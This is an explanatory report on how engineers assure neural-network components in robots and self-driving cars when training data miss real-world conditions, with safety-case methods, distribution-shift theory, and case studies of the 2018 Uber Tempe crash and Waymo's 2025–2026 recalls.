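# Assuring learned components in autonomous systems when training misses real-world conditions

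## What does it mean to assure a learned component as safe?

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Cars, aircraft and robots use these components for tasks that programmers have been unable to write as rules, especially recognising what is in a camera image. Researchers call them learning-enabled components, or LECs. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applies the term to any functional component whose behaviour developers can refine with information gathered through experience.

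Assuring a system as safe means giving good reasons to believe that it will cause harm no more often than a stated limit allows. Engineers do this for aircraft flight controls and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. The usual methods are hard to apply to learned components, partly because no training dataset contains everything a machine will meet outdoors.

*MoDALAS*, a 2021 paper by Langford, Chan and colleagues at Michigan State University, states that where training does not fully capture the real world, a learned component's response "to untrained phenomena is uncertain, and therefore cannot be assured as safe". Untrained phenomena here are real-world conditions that the training data contained rarely or not at all. Experiments can test whether the response is uncertain, but whether uncertainty rules out assuring it as safe depends on what assurance requires.

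### A detector without a written specification

Suppose a small wheeled robot patrols a construction site. Its obstacle detector draws a labelled box around each person or vehicle in the camera images, and the control software steers and brakes accordingly. The developers trained the detector mostly on images from clear days. Then a lorry tips out gravel, and dust drifts across the robot's path. Langford built a very similar rover and simulated the dust.

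In conventional software, a programmer writes out the steps that lead from input to output. The detector is instead a deep neural network, a series of layers that each perform a simple calculation. Each layer takes a list of numbers x (for the first layer, the brightness values of the pixels), multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a fixed non-linear function f. The output, f(Wx + b), becomes the input of the next layer. With arbitrary weights the final output is useless, so the network has to be trained. People draw a box around each object in thousands of images and label it, and a training program compares the network's output with their answers. The program computes the loss, a number that measures the size of the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats. When the loss stops falling, the developers freeze the weights and test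 the network on separate images.

Langford trained and tested one detector in this way on KITTI, a public collection of images from a car-mounted camera. The detector found 88% of the objects in unaltered images, including 94% of the vehicles but only 70% of the pedestrians and cyclists.

Nobody in this process writes down what a person looks like or what the detector should do in dust. The US National Academies' expert report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a conventional component has a written functional specification, while a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response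 between their two labels. Informally, this is plausible for a pedestrian at twelve metres when the training images show pedestrians at ten and fifteen, but it is much less clear which training examples a pedestrian in a dust cloud would lie between.

Training also lowers the average error over the whole collection, which tends to favour accuracy on common scenes over accuracy on rare ones. The network may learn any regularity that lowers the loss, whether or not it makes sense for the task. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The construction-site detector's behaviour in dust is likewise a by-product of training on something else. Its developers can observe that behaviour by running the detector, but they have no document that describes it.

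### A justified bound on failure

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish making a system more reliable from assuring it. They argue that much work on AI has made systems more reliable without assuring them. To assure a system, engineers need sound reasons to believe that it will fail no more often than a stated bound allows. A failure here is any departure from the behaviour that people specified or could reasonably expect. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its frequency, so limiting how often a harm of fixed severity occurs also limits the risk. They roughly associate weak assurance with failure rates around 1 in 1,000, modest assurance with 1 in a million, and strong assurance with 1 in a billion, which is about the maximum hourly rate of catastrophic failures allowed for commercial aircraft.

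"Not assured as safe" therefore describes the state of the justification, and "unsafe" describes the machine. The detector may work well in dust. When Langford varied the density and intensity of simulated dust clouds, some had little effect on how many objects the detector found, others degraded its performance, and others left it useless. Before such a test, an engineer who calls the detector "not assured" in dust is making no claim about how it performs there. Calling it "unsafe" would require evidence. An assured system can still fail, since a bound of one failure in a million demands allows for that one. A robot with no recorded failures may also have no assurance if it has been in service for only a week. Someone deciding whether to let the robot operate among people can be right to treat "unsafe" and "not assured" alike, but an unsafe detector needs changing, whereas an unassured one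 may need only evidence.

It also matters whether the safety claim is about the component or the whole system. If the detector on Langford's rover misses a person in the dust, the component has failed. But it also carries an ultrasonic range finder, and if the rover is moving slowly enough for that sensor to trigger the brakes in time, nobody gets hurt. Safety engineers would call the missed detection a fault that the larger system tolerated.

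A whole system can be assured without first assuring every part. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of approaches. At one end, the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. At the other end, the dependability perspective, they trust the component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that check or override it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the guards, and hold that such designs can provide strong assurance of the whole system while assuming little about its learned parts. The 2021 article *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* uses the term "assured autonomy" for the same goal, in which safeguards keep a vehicle's behaviour safe even when a component trained on incomplete data does not work correctly.

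Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, however, that a guard often has to perceive the world too. To check a car's planned path, a guard needs the positions of the other vehicles, which are hard to get on a public road without another learned component. It is also not enough for each component to meet its own requirements, because many serious failures come from unanticipated interactions among components that do, sometimes triggered by a component fault. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples include the loss of Air France flight 447 and the crashes connected with MCAS, the automatic control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

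In practice, engineers start with safety requirements for the system, analyse how each component could contribute to a hazard, and derive requirements for that component (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*). For example, "the robot must not strike a person" might become "the detector must find a standing adult within ten metres in at least 99 of 100 images". The figure depends on the rest of the design, since a slower robot with better brakes can meet the same system requirement with a worse detector.

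### Claims, argument and evidence

Engineers set out such reasoning in a safety case, a document that presents a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Many authors say "assurance case", a broader term that also covers properties such as security. Bloomfield and Rushby describe such a case as consisting of claims about the system or its surroundings, evidence from observations, measurements or experiments, and an argument that leads from the evidence through intermediate claims to one main claim.

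Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The reference document for GSN is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a claim is a "goal", an item of evidence is a "solution", and a "strategy" explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. Other symbols record the context in which a claim applies and the assumptions it depends on.

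Langford gives a small example for a patrolling rover. The top goal is that the rover can successfully patrol its environment. This goal has three subgoals: the rover visits each waypoint within the time allowed, avoids collisions, and keeps its power at a safe level. The waypoint goal has an attached assumption that the rover can reach all the waypoints. The collision goal links to a separate diagram with its own argument about safe navigation. Each branch ends in a solution, such as a check on when the rover last visited each waypoint.

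To extend the collision branch to the construction site, an engineer adds the goal "the detector finds people in time for the rover to stop" under "the rover avoids collisions". The engineer then places a solution, "results on 5,000 test images", under the new goal and a note of context, "an active construction site, including dusty periods", beside it. If all 5,000 images show clear air, the diagram has a visible gap, because the evidence doesn't cover the dusty periods in the context. The engineer could gather evidence about dust, add a branch about the range finder, or remove the dusty periods from the context and keep the rover indoors on those days. Adding an assumption that dust makes no difference to the detector would make the diagram look complete, but the evidence still wouldn't cover dust.

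### Permitted conditions and their frequencies

The environment stated in a safety case is called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to operate. The National Academies use the example of an automated driving system that may run only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. Safety claims hold only within the ODD, and according to Hodge and colleagues, nobody can assume that the guarantees still apply once a vehicle leaves it. Vehicles do leave their ODD, for example when someone imports a car designed for American roads into Britain, where the layout, traffic and weather all differ.

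An ODD lists conditions without giving their frequencies. The operational profile supplies those, as the probability with which each kind of input occurs in actual use. A bound on failure needs both, since the overall failure rate is a sum over conditions:

P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition)

A hypothetical example shows how much the profile matters. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 10,000 in clear air and 1 in 10 in dust. If 0.1% of encounters with people happen in dust, it misses about 1 person in 5,000 overall. If the same robot works in a quarry where 20% of encounters happen in dust, it misses about 1 in 50. The miss rate is a hundred times higher, although the detector and the list of permitted conditions are the same. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby insist that statistical tests must be random draws from an accurate operational profile, and warn that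 simply using a system "randomly" does not produce such draws.

The same calculation limits the Michigan State claim. Suppose the rate at which the detector misses people in dust is unknown and could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. At the original site, where 0.1% of encounters happen in dust, the overall miss rate is then between about 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 900. An engineer can justify the 1 in 900 bound knowing nothing about dust except how often it occurs. Without knowing how the detector responds to dust, the engineer can't justify a tighter bound, and safety-critical uses generally need a much tighter one. The reasoning also assumes that someone put dust on the list and measured how often it occurs.

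### Outside the ODD, or outside the training data?

Hodge and colleagues represent the situation as nested regions. The largest, W (the world), contains all the data that a system could encounter. C, the ODD, lies inside W. M, the part of the ODD that the trained model adequately covers, lies inside C. M has holes, which they label B, where the model makes errors even though the inputs seem to be ones it covers. Their examples concern a traffic-sign detector, and the right-hand column of the table adds corresponding examples for the construction-site robot.

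| Region | Traffic signs, after Hodge and colleagues | Obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| In W, outside C | A Chinese sign, for a car developed for the European market | The robot rolls out of the site onto a public road |
| In C, outside M | A rare sign that appears in only a few training images | Dust, on a site where the ODD allows dusty days |
| In B, a hole in M | A sign that the model failed to learn because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score | Crouching workers, present in the training images but still missed |

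An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the distribution behind the training data would never, or hardly ever, produce it. The ODD records the conditions in which the component is permitted to operate, so an input can be OOD but inside the ODD, or the reverse. Dust on a site that allows dusty days is inside the ODD, but it is OOD if the training data included little or no dust. A manufacturer might also train a detector on images from day and night, then permit its use only by day. Images taken at night would then be in-distribution but outside the ODD. The detector may well perform correctly on them, but the safety case does not cover its use at night.

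The dusty site is the more dangerous of these two mismatches because the robot is still permitted to operate there. Redrawing the ODD can help, but only for conditions that somebody has thought of and that the robot or its operator can recognise in time. Even within a narrow ODD, a system in what the National Academies call an open world will meet new kinds of object. For example, an unfamiliar vehicle can appear on a sunny freeway. For a car meant to drive anywhere, C equals W, as Hodge and colleagues note, so every condition that training missed falls inside the ODD.

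Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" in a deliberately broad sense that includes the holes marked B. In the stricter statistical sense, a crouching worker is in-distribution, because the training images included such workers, even though the model learned them badly. The distinction matters for testing because more test images like the training images will eventually expose a type B hole, but no number of clear-weather images will show what the detector does in dust.

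### Three ways for the data to shift

Distribution shift is a difference in statistics between the training data and the inputs a component receives in use. If x is the input, here a camera image, and y is the correct label, such as "pedestrian", then p(x) is the probability of receiving a given image, and p(y|x) is the probability that a given label is right for that image. Hodge and colleagues define each of the main kinds of shift by which of these probabilities changes.

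- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. A vision model trained on daytime images goes into service at night. The images are darker and have less contrast, but the right label for any particular image is what it always was. Dust belongs here too.
- **Label shift:** p(y) changes while p(x|y), the range of appearances that goes with each label, stays the same. A car trained on motorway traffic begins to work in town centres. Pedestrians look as they did before, but there are far more of them. In the extreme case a class appears that was absent from training altogether, which is how Hodge and colleagues illustrate this kind of shift.
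- **Concept shift:** p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. A road operator decides that loose cardboard, which the annotators had marked as harmless, now counts as an obstacle. The camera delivers the same images as before, and some of the old answers have become wrong.

Real changes usually involve more than one type of shift. The American car in Britain encounters different weather and vehicles, which is covariate shift, but also yellow lines that have a different meaning. The statistics can also shift without any single input being unusual. In the town centre, each pedestrian may closely resemble one in the training images, so a check on one image at a time could find nothing unusual. Yet a detector that is weak on pedestrians makes many more mistakes per hour there than expected from its motorway tests.

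## Which real-world conditions does training miss, and what has happened when systems met them?

The construction-site robot's training did not include dust. Training can miss a condition for several reasons, and collecting more data helps with only some of them.

### Why conditions go missing

The simplest reason training misses some conditions is that they are rare. In 2018 an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The city later counted the people who used that stretch of road, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) included the results in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The northbound lanes carried about 16,800 vehicles a day, but a one-day count found only 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists. The NTSB said even that was probably high because there was a musical event nearby.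 A camera recording everything on that road would capture about 250 vehicles for each pedestrian.

A condition that is rare on any one trip can still be common across a fleet. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides over half a million trips a week, according to its statement in WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026). At that volume, a condition that occurs on 1 trip in 100,000 would occur about five times a week.

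Other conditions are too dangerous or expensive to record. For example, recording what a car's sensors pick up as it enters deep floodwater requires driving a car into it. Engineers can simulate such scenes, but a simulator contains only what somebody has built into it. Langford could measure a detector's performance in dust because he had added dust clouds to his simulation. Without them, the detector could have scored well on the same tests without being tested in dust.

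Training data can also lack some combinations of ordinary factors. Suppose an engineer describes street scenes by ten factors, such as lighting, rain and the number of pedestrians, and gives each factor five possible values. That makes 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations. A dataset of a million images could include every value of every factor thousands of times and still omit at least 89% of the combinations. Most of the missing combinations probably resemble scenes in the dataset and will cause no trouble, but the developers do not know which ones are the exceptions.

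Some conditions did not exist when the developers collected their data. Road crews put out cones overnight, and manufacturers introduce new kinds of vehicle. A company can also take its system somewhere new, as Waymo did when it began freeway service in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Its cars then had to handle closed lanes at freeway speeds.

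### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is a condition that developers can describe without knowing how it affects the component. Dust was a known unknown before Langford ran his simulations. An unknown unknown is a condition that developers have not thought of. They can respond to a known unknown by testing it, collecting data on it or excluding it from the operational design domain (ODD), but they cannot do any of these for an unknown unknown.

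A condition that is routine for one group can be unknown to another. California Highway Patrol officers sometimes create a "traffic break" by weaving slowly across all the lanes of a freeway with their lights on, so that nobody can pass while a crew clears the road ahead. The motoring journalist Mack Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that he had never heard of this when he moved to California, but the first time he met one, he guessed what the officers wanted and stayed behind them. On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, then stayed back with the other traffic after officers blocked it with their patrol cars, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. If Waymo's engineers had never considered traffic breaks, this was an unknown unknown for them. If they had, it was either a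 known unknown or a condition they wrongly believed the software could handle.

Many documented failures involve familiar conditions. Waymo knew about closed roads long before its 2026 recalls. In April 2024, one of its cars pulled over in a coned-off area near a San Francisco freeway ramp, and other cars followed it into the closure. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that six Waymos were involved and that the company took up to half an hour to clear them.

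In a July 2026 letter, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), likewise told all developers of automated vehicles that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". The accompanying announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, describes driverless vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to recognise flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

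Recalls probably overrepresent familiar conditions, since a company can identify a defect more easily when the same thing happens repeatedly. A strange event that happens once may never lead to a recall. Even so, these cases show that listing a condition does not guarantee that the system will handle it correctly.

### Finding the link that failed

An automated vehicle has to perceive what is around it, predict how those things will move, and choose a response. Its developers and operators also have to keep it within its ODD. Any of these can fail. If the construction-site robot misses a worker in the dust, perception has failed. If it detects the worker but expects him to stand still when he is walking, prediction has failed. If it correctly expects him to cross its path and keeps going, it has chosen the wrong response. If the site's rules should have kept the robot indoors that day, the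 developers or operators have failed to keep it within its ODD.

Public reports often identify the link, but they rarely show what the training data contained. The form US manufacturers use to report a recall has a field headed "Description of the cause", which Waymo left blank in its 2026 filings on flooded roads and freeway construction zones. The filings also do not state which parts of the software were learned and which were written by engineers. A car that drove into a closed lane may have been trained on thousands of closed lanes. These cases are therefore good evidence of how whole systems behave in difficult conditions, but weaker evidence that missing training data caused the behaviour.

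### The pedestrian in Tempe

The car in Tempe was a Volvo SUV with an automated driving system that Uber was developing. On the evening of 18 March 2018, it was travelling at about 44 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road where there was no crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The hardest braking the software permitted, 7 m/s², would have stopped the car from that speed in about 28 metres once fully applied.

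The software labeled each object and predicted its path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labeled "other", so it treated them as stationary. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
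|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

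At 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, which counted as an emergency. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The operator received no alert when that second began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. When the second ended, the software slowed the car only gradually, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, even to make it less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

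Fortune (2019) quotes an earlier NTSB finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report specifies that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their speed that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian.

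Perception, prediction and response failed in turn. The ODD limit did not help, because Uber's restrictions in Tempe excluded highways, heavy rain, snow and speeds above 45 mph but allowed driving on a dry road at night. It was also easy to foresee that people might cross there, because the median beside the crash site had a brick feature that looked like a path and four signs telling people not to cross.

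The unstable labels are consistent with a learned component responding unpredictably to something it has rarely encountered, here a person walking beside a bicycle. But the report does not describe the training data, and the labels alone did not make the crash inevitable. The sensors had tracked a moving object for more than five seconds, but the software failed to predict its path, largely because engineers had designed it to discard an object's history whenever the label changed. Uber later changed the software to keep that history and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking could not prevent a collision. Uber told investigators that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

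The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor oversight of its operators, had contributed to the crash. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked recordings to see whether the remaining one was watching the road.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

Perception seems to have worked better in the flood case. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an unoccupied car that reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". WSOC-TV, citing local coverage, reports that floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on 4 April.

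The clearest failure was that the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. The software may also have recognised the water but underestimated its depth, though the filing does not make this clear. Either way, a better water detector alone would not have saved the car. Someone also had to decide how sure the software should be that a road is passable before driving on, and a cautious rule would make cars stop for many harmless puddles.

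Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, it narrowed the ODD as a temporary remedy while it developed a permanent fix. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This works only if the company can predict where roads will flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the April restrictions had not been enough.

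### Hand signals and school buses

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one over closed freeway lanes and one over junctions where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes both. The second recall followed a crash on 8 May. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

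The software had recognised the signal correctly. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo's analysis found the system did not reliably keep following an instruction while the person who gave it was out of sight. The failure therefore lay mainly in the response the software chose. It resembles the failure in Tempe, where the software also lost information it had already gathered. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo finished updating them on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

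Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars stopped, or began to stop, for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights had gone off or the stop arm had retracted. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says it designed the system to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This suggests that two reasonable aims conflicted, and that the fault was again in the response the system chose. Waymo's update may not have solved the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed, and most of the violations under review happened after Waymo reported that it was in place, according to The Straits Times.

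A routing error can also take a vehicle outside its ODD. In October 2025, one sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, and a driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which finds Waymo's overall crash record strong, describes this crash but does not attribute it to any failure to recognise an object.

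The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, but an investigation does not establish that any link failed.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones through most of 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' detection of closures. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

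Waymo says that in the May events the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a perception failure, and the second is a failure in choosing a response. Better recognition would address only the first, since a car could identify the cones and still drive between them to avoid something else. For Phoenix, the only explanation in the filing is that the cars did not recognise the signs.

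Shared software also makes failures cluster in time. Five cars made the same kind of error on one day and seven on another. An earlier recall followed the same pattern. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes a "rare scenario" in Phoenix that produced two incidents on a single day in December 2023. Human drivers respond to an odd road layout in different ways, but cars running identical software are more likely to repeat one another's mistakes. A condition that is rare for each car can therefore cause many failures in a few hours.

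Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June to update their software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. By 29 June, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

The incursions continued, and according to AutoSpies, Waymo's November filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Tiền Phong adds that Waymo had restricted its cars' ODD on 6 November to prevent such incidents, so the last three happened after both a software remedy and the new restriction. None of the eleven caused a collision or an injury. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed.

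California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles in the state, had already barred Waymo on 11 November from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The department cited three Waymos entering a closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November and the traffic break on Interstate 280 the next day. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets.

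The restriction has no end date. According to CBS News, the DMV will review it once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo can still drive on California's surface streets, and it plans to continue freeway testing with a specialist behind the wheel.

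## Why do good test results not carry over to untrained conditions?

A long, clean record on open freeways would not give California's Department of Motor Vehicles the evidence it wants about construction zones. The Michigan State claim is one explanation, and it has three premises: training omitted a condition, nothing else constrains the component's response to that condition, and assurance requires a justified bound on harm. If all three are true, good results in other conditions cannot provide that assurance, because an unconstrained response could be wrong every time.

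An omission from the training data may be harmless. Suppose the developers of the construction-site robot recorded all their images between Monday and Friday. Saturday is then an untrained condition, but engineers would not worry about it, because they know from experience rather than from the training data that workers look the same on Saturdays. Dust, however, changes the images, and engineers have no comparable knowledge of how the detector will respond. The concern about dust therefore depends largely on the premise that nothing besides the training data constrains the detector's response.

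Assurance by definition requires a bound, but people disagree about what kind. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a "binary" view, in which engineers establish exactly where a system is safe, with a "probabilistic" view, in which they measure how likely it is to fail. The paper favours the probabilistic view because the boundary of safe behaviour is hard to locate in a complex AI system. This view makes assurance more achievable in familiar conditions, because a few failures no longer rule it out. It helps less with an untrained condition such as dust, because its probabilities are empirical, meaning that they come from observed data, and there is no data on a condition that nobody has observed.

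### What a test score measures

Bensalem and colleagues define a network's generalisation error as

G = Σ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} × O(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the correct answer, and O(x) is the probability of x in the operational profile. The term 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, so each input the network gets wrong adds its probability to the total. The total is the probability of failure on a random demand, a reliability measure in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

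Developers can't calculate G directly, because they don't have the correct answer and the probability for every possible image. They estimate it by running the network on a test set and counting the errors. If the test images are independent random draws from the operational profile, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is no more than √(ln 20 / (2n)) above the measured one, where n is the number of images. For 5,000 images, that margin is about 1.7 percentage points.

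The calculation is valid only for the distribution the test images came from. Developers usually make a test set by holding back part of the collection they train on, so the test set probably lacks whatever the training set lacks. If all 5,000 images show clear air, the margin of 1.7 points applies only to clear air and does not account for how the robot would perform in a dust storm.

In *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) trace the standard theory of why training works back nearly a century. They note that its definitions assume, often without stating it, that the training data and the inputs in use come from one distribution. They drop this assumption from their own definitions, but add that the two distributions must still be related in some way for the learning problem to be solvable.

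### One input in ten thousand

Splitting the sum for G into familiar and untrained inputs shows how much the restriction matters. Let e be the fraction of inputs that come from untrained conditions, p the failure rate on familiar inputs, and q the failure rate on untrained ones. Then

G = (1 − e)p + eq

Testing on familiar inputs estimates p. If nothing constrains q, it could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so G lies between (1 − e)p and (1 − e)p + e. The bound of 1 in 900 for the dusty construction site was calculated this way.

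If a much better component fails on one familiar input in a million (p = 0.000001) and one input in ten thousand comes from an untrained condition (e = 0.0001), its overall failure rate is between about 1 and 101 per million. The table shows how different improvements would change that range.

| Change to the starting case | Lowest possible rate, per million | Highest possible rate, per million |
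|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 101 |
| Ten times fewer failures on familiar inputs | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| No failures at all on familiar inputs | 0 | 100 |
| Untrained inputs ten times rarer | 1 | 11 |
| Evidence that the component fails on at most 1% of untrained inputs | 1 | 2 |

A perfect score on familiar inputs barely lowers the upper limit on the failure rate, but even rough evidence that the component handles 99% of untrained inputs lowers it by a factor of 50. Without such evidence, developers who want to claim a failure rate of one in a billion have to show that untrained inputs make up less than a billionth of the total. They also have to estimate e from experience, which is hard when nobody has thought of some of the conditions.

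An engineer could reasonably assume that a detector won't fail on every unfamiliar image. A guess that it fails on 10% of them would lower the upper limit to 11 per million. But the safety claim would then depend mostly on that guess, which the engineer would have to justify with evidence other than the test results on familiar inputs.

### A limit based on comparing two domains

One possible source of justification is a comparison between the old conditions and the new ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a widely used bound of this kind for yes-or-no classification. For the robot, the question could be whether a patch of the image contains a person. Leaving out a correction for sample size, the bound is

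ε(T) ≤ ε(S) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The training data come from the source domain S, here clear air, and the network is used in the target domain T, here dust. Developers can measure the trained network's error rate in clear air, ε(S), and want to limit its error rate in dust, ε(T).

The term d(S, T) measures how much the two domains differ for networks of a given type. Any two such networks have one rate of disagreement in clear air and one in dust. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all possible pairs of networks. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled images, because they can check whether two networks disagree without knowing which is right.

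The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in clear air and in dust that any single network could achieve. If the dust is so thick that no image contains enough information to find a person, no network does well in both domains and λ is large.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint network. In dust, the trained network's error rate is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two networks disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate in dust exceeds their disagreement rate in clear air by at most ½d. In clear air, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if the trained network is wrong on 1% of clear images, ½d is 5% and λ is 2%, it is wrong on at most 8% of dusty images.

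Such numbers are hard to get for a modern detector. Estimating λ requires labelled dusty images, and developers with enough of those could measure the error in dust directly. Without these images, developers have to assume that λ is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that making the domains look more alike is not enough if no single classifier has a low error on both.

The divergence also tends to be large for flexible networks. Suppose the class includes one network that answers "yes" for dusty images and "no" for clear ones, and another that always answers "no". These two never disagree on clear images and always disagree on dusty ones, so ½d equals 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

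The bound's correction for sample size grows with the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a hypothetical class with a VC dimension of one million, and a million unlabelled images from each domain, the correction alone is about 21, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound helps explain what must be true for performance to carry over, but an engineer could rarely use its numerical value in a safety case.

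### Why a better algorithm does not remove the problem

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether a better learning algorithm could do without these terms. In their setting, the algorithm receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target. For the robot, that would mean labelled images taken in clear air and unlabelled images taken in dust.

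Covariate shift is the assumption that the right label for any particular input is the same in the training and target domains. Two other common assumptions are that the unlabelled distributions in the two domains are similar, and that some classifier in a known class does well in both. Covariate shift combined with only one of these provably cannot guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks labelled examples from the target domain.

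One of their examples shows the difficulty using twelve evenly spaced points on a line. Numbered from the left, the odd points are target points labeled 1, and the even points are source points labeled 0. Each available classifier cuts the line once, labeling everything to the left of the cut 1 and everything to the right 0. Covariate shift holds because no point appears in both domains, so no point's label differs between them. Because the source and target points alternate, the two distributions become almost indistinguishable to these classifiers as the spacing shrinks. Yet any cut that makes no mistakes on the source gets at least five of the six target points wrong.

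Real images are not arranged like the twelve points, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that learning often carries over in practice. Their theorems concern what anyone can guarantee. An engineer who dismisses the twelve points as contrived is making an extra assumption, such as that similar inputs deserve similar answers (smoothness). That assumption may well hold for construction sites, but only knowledge of those sites can justify it.

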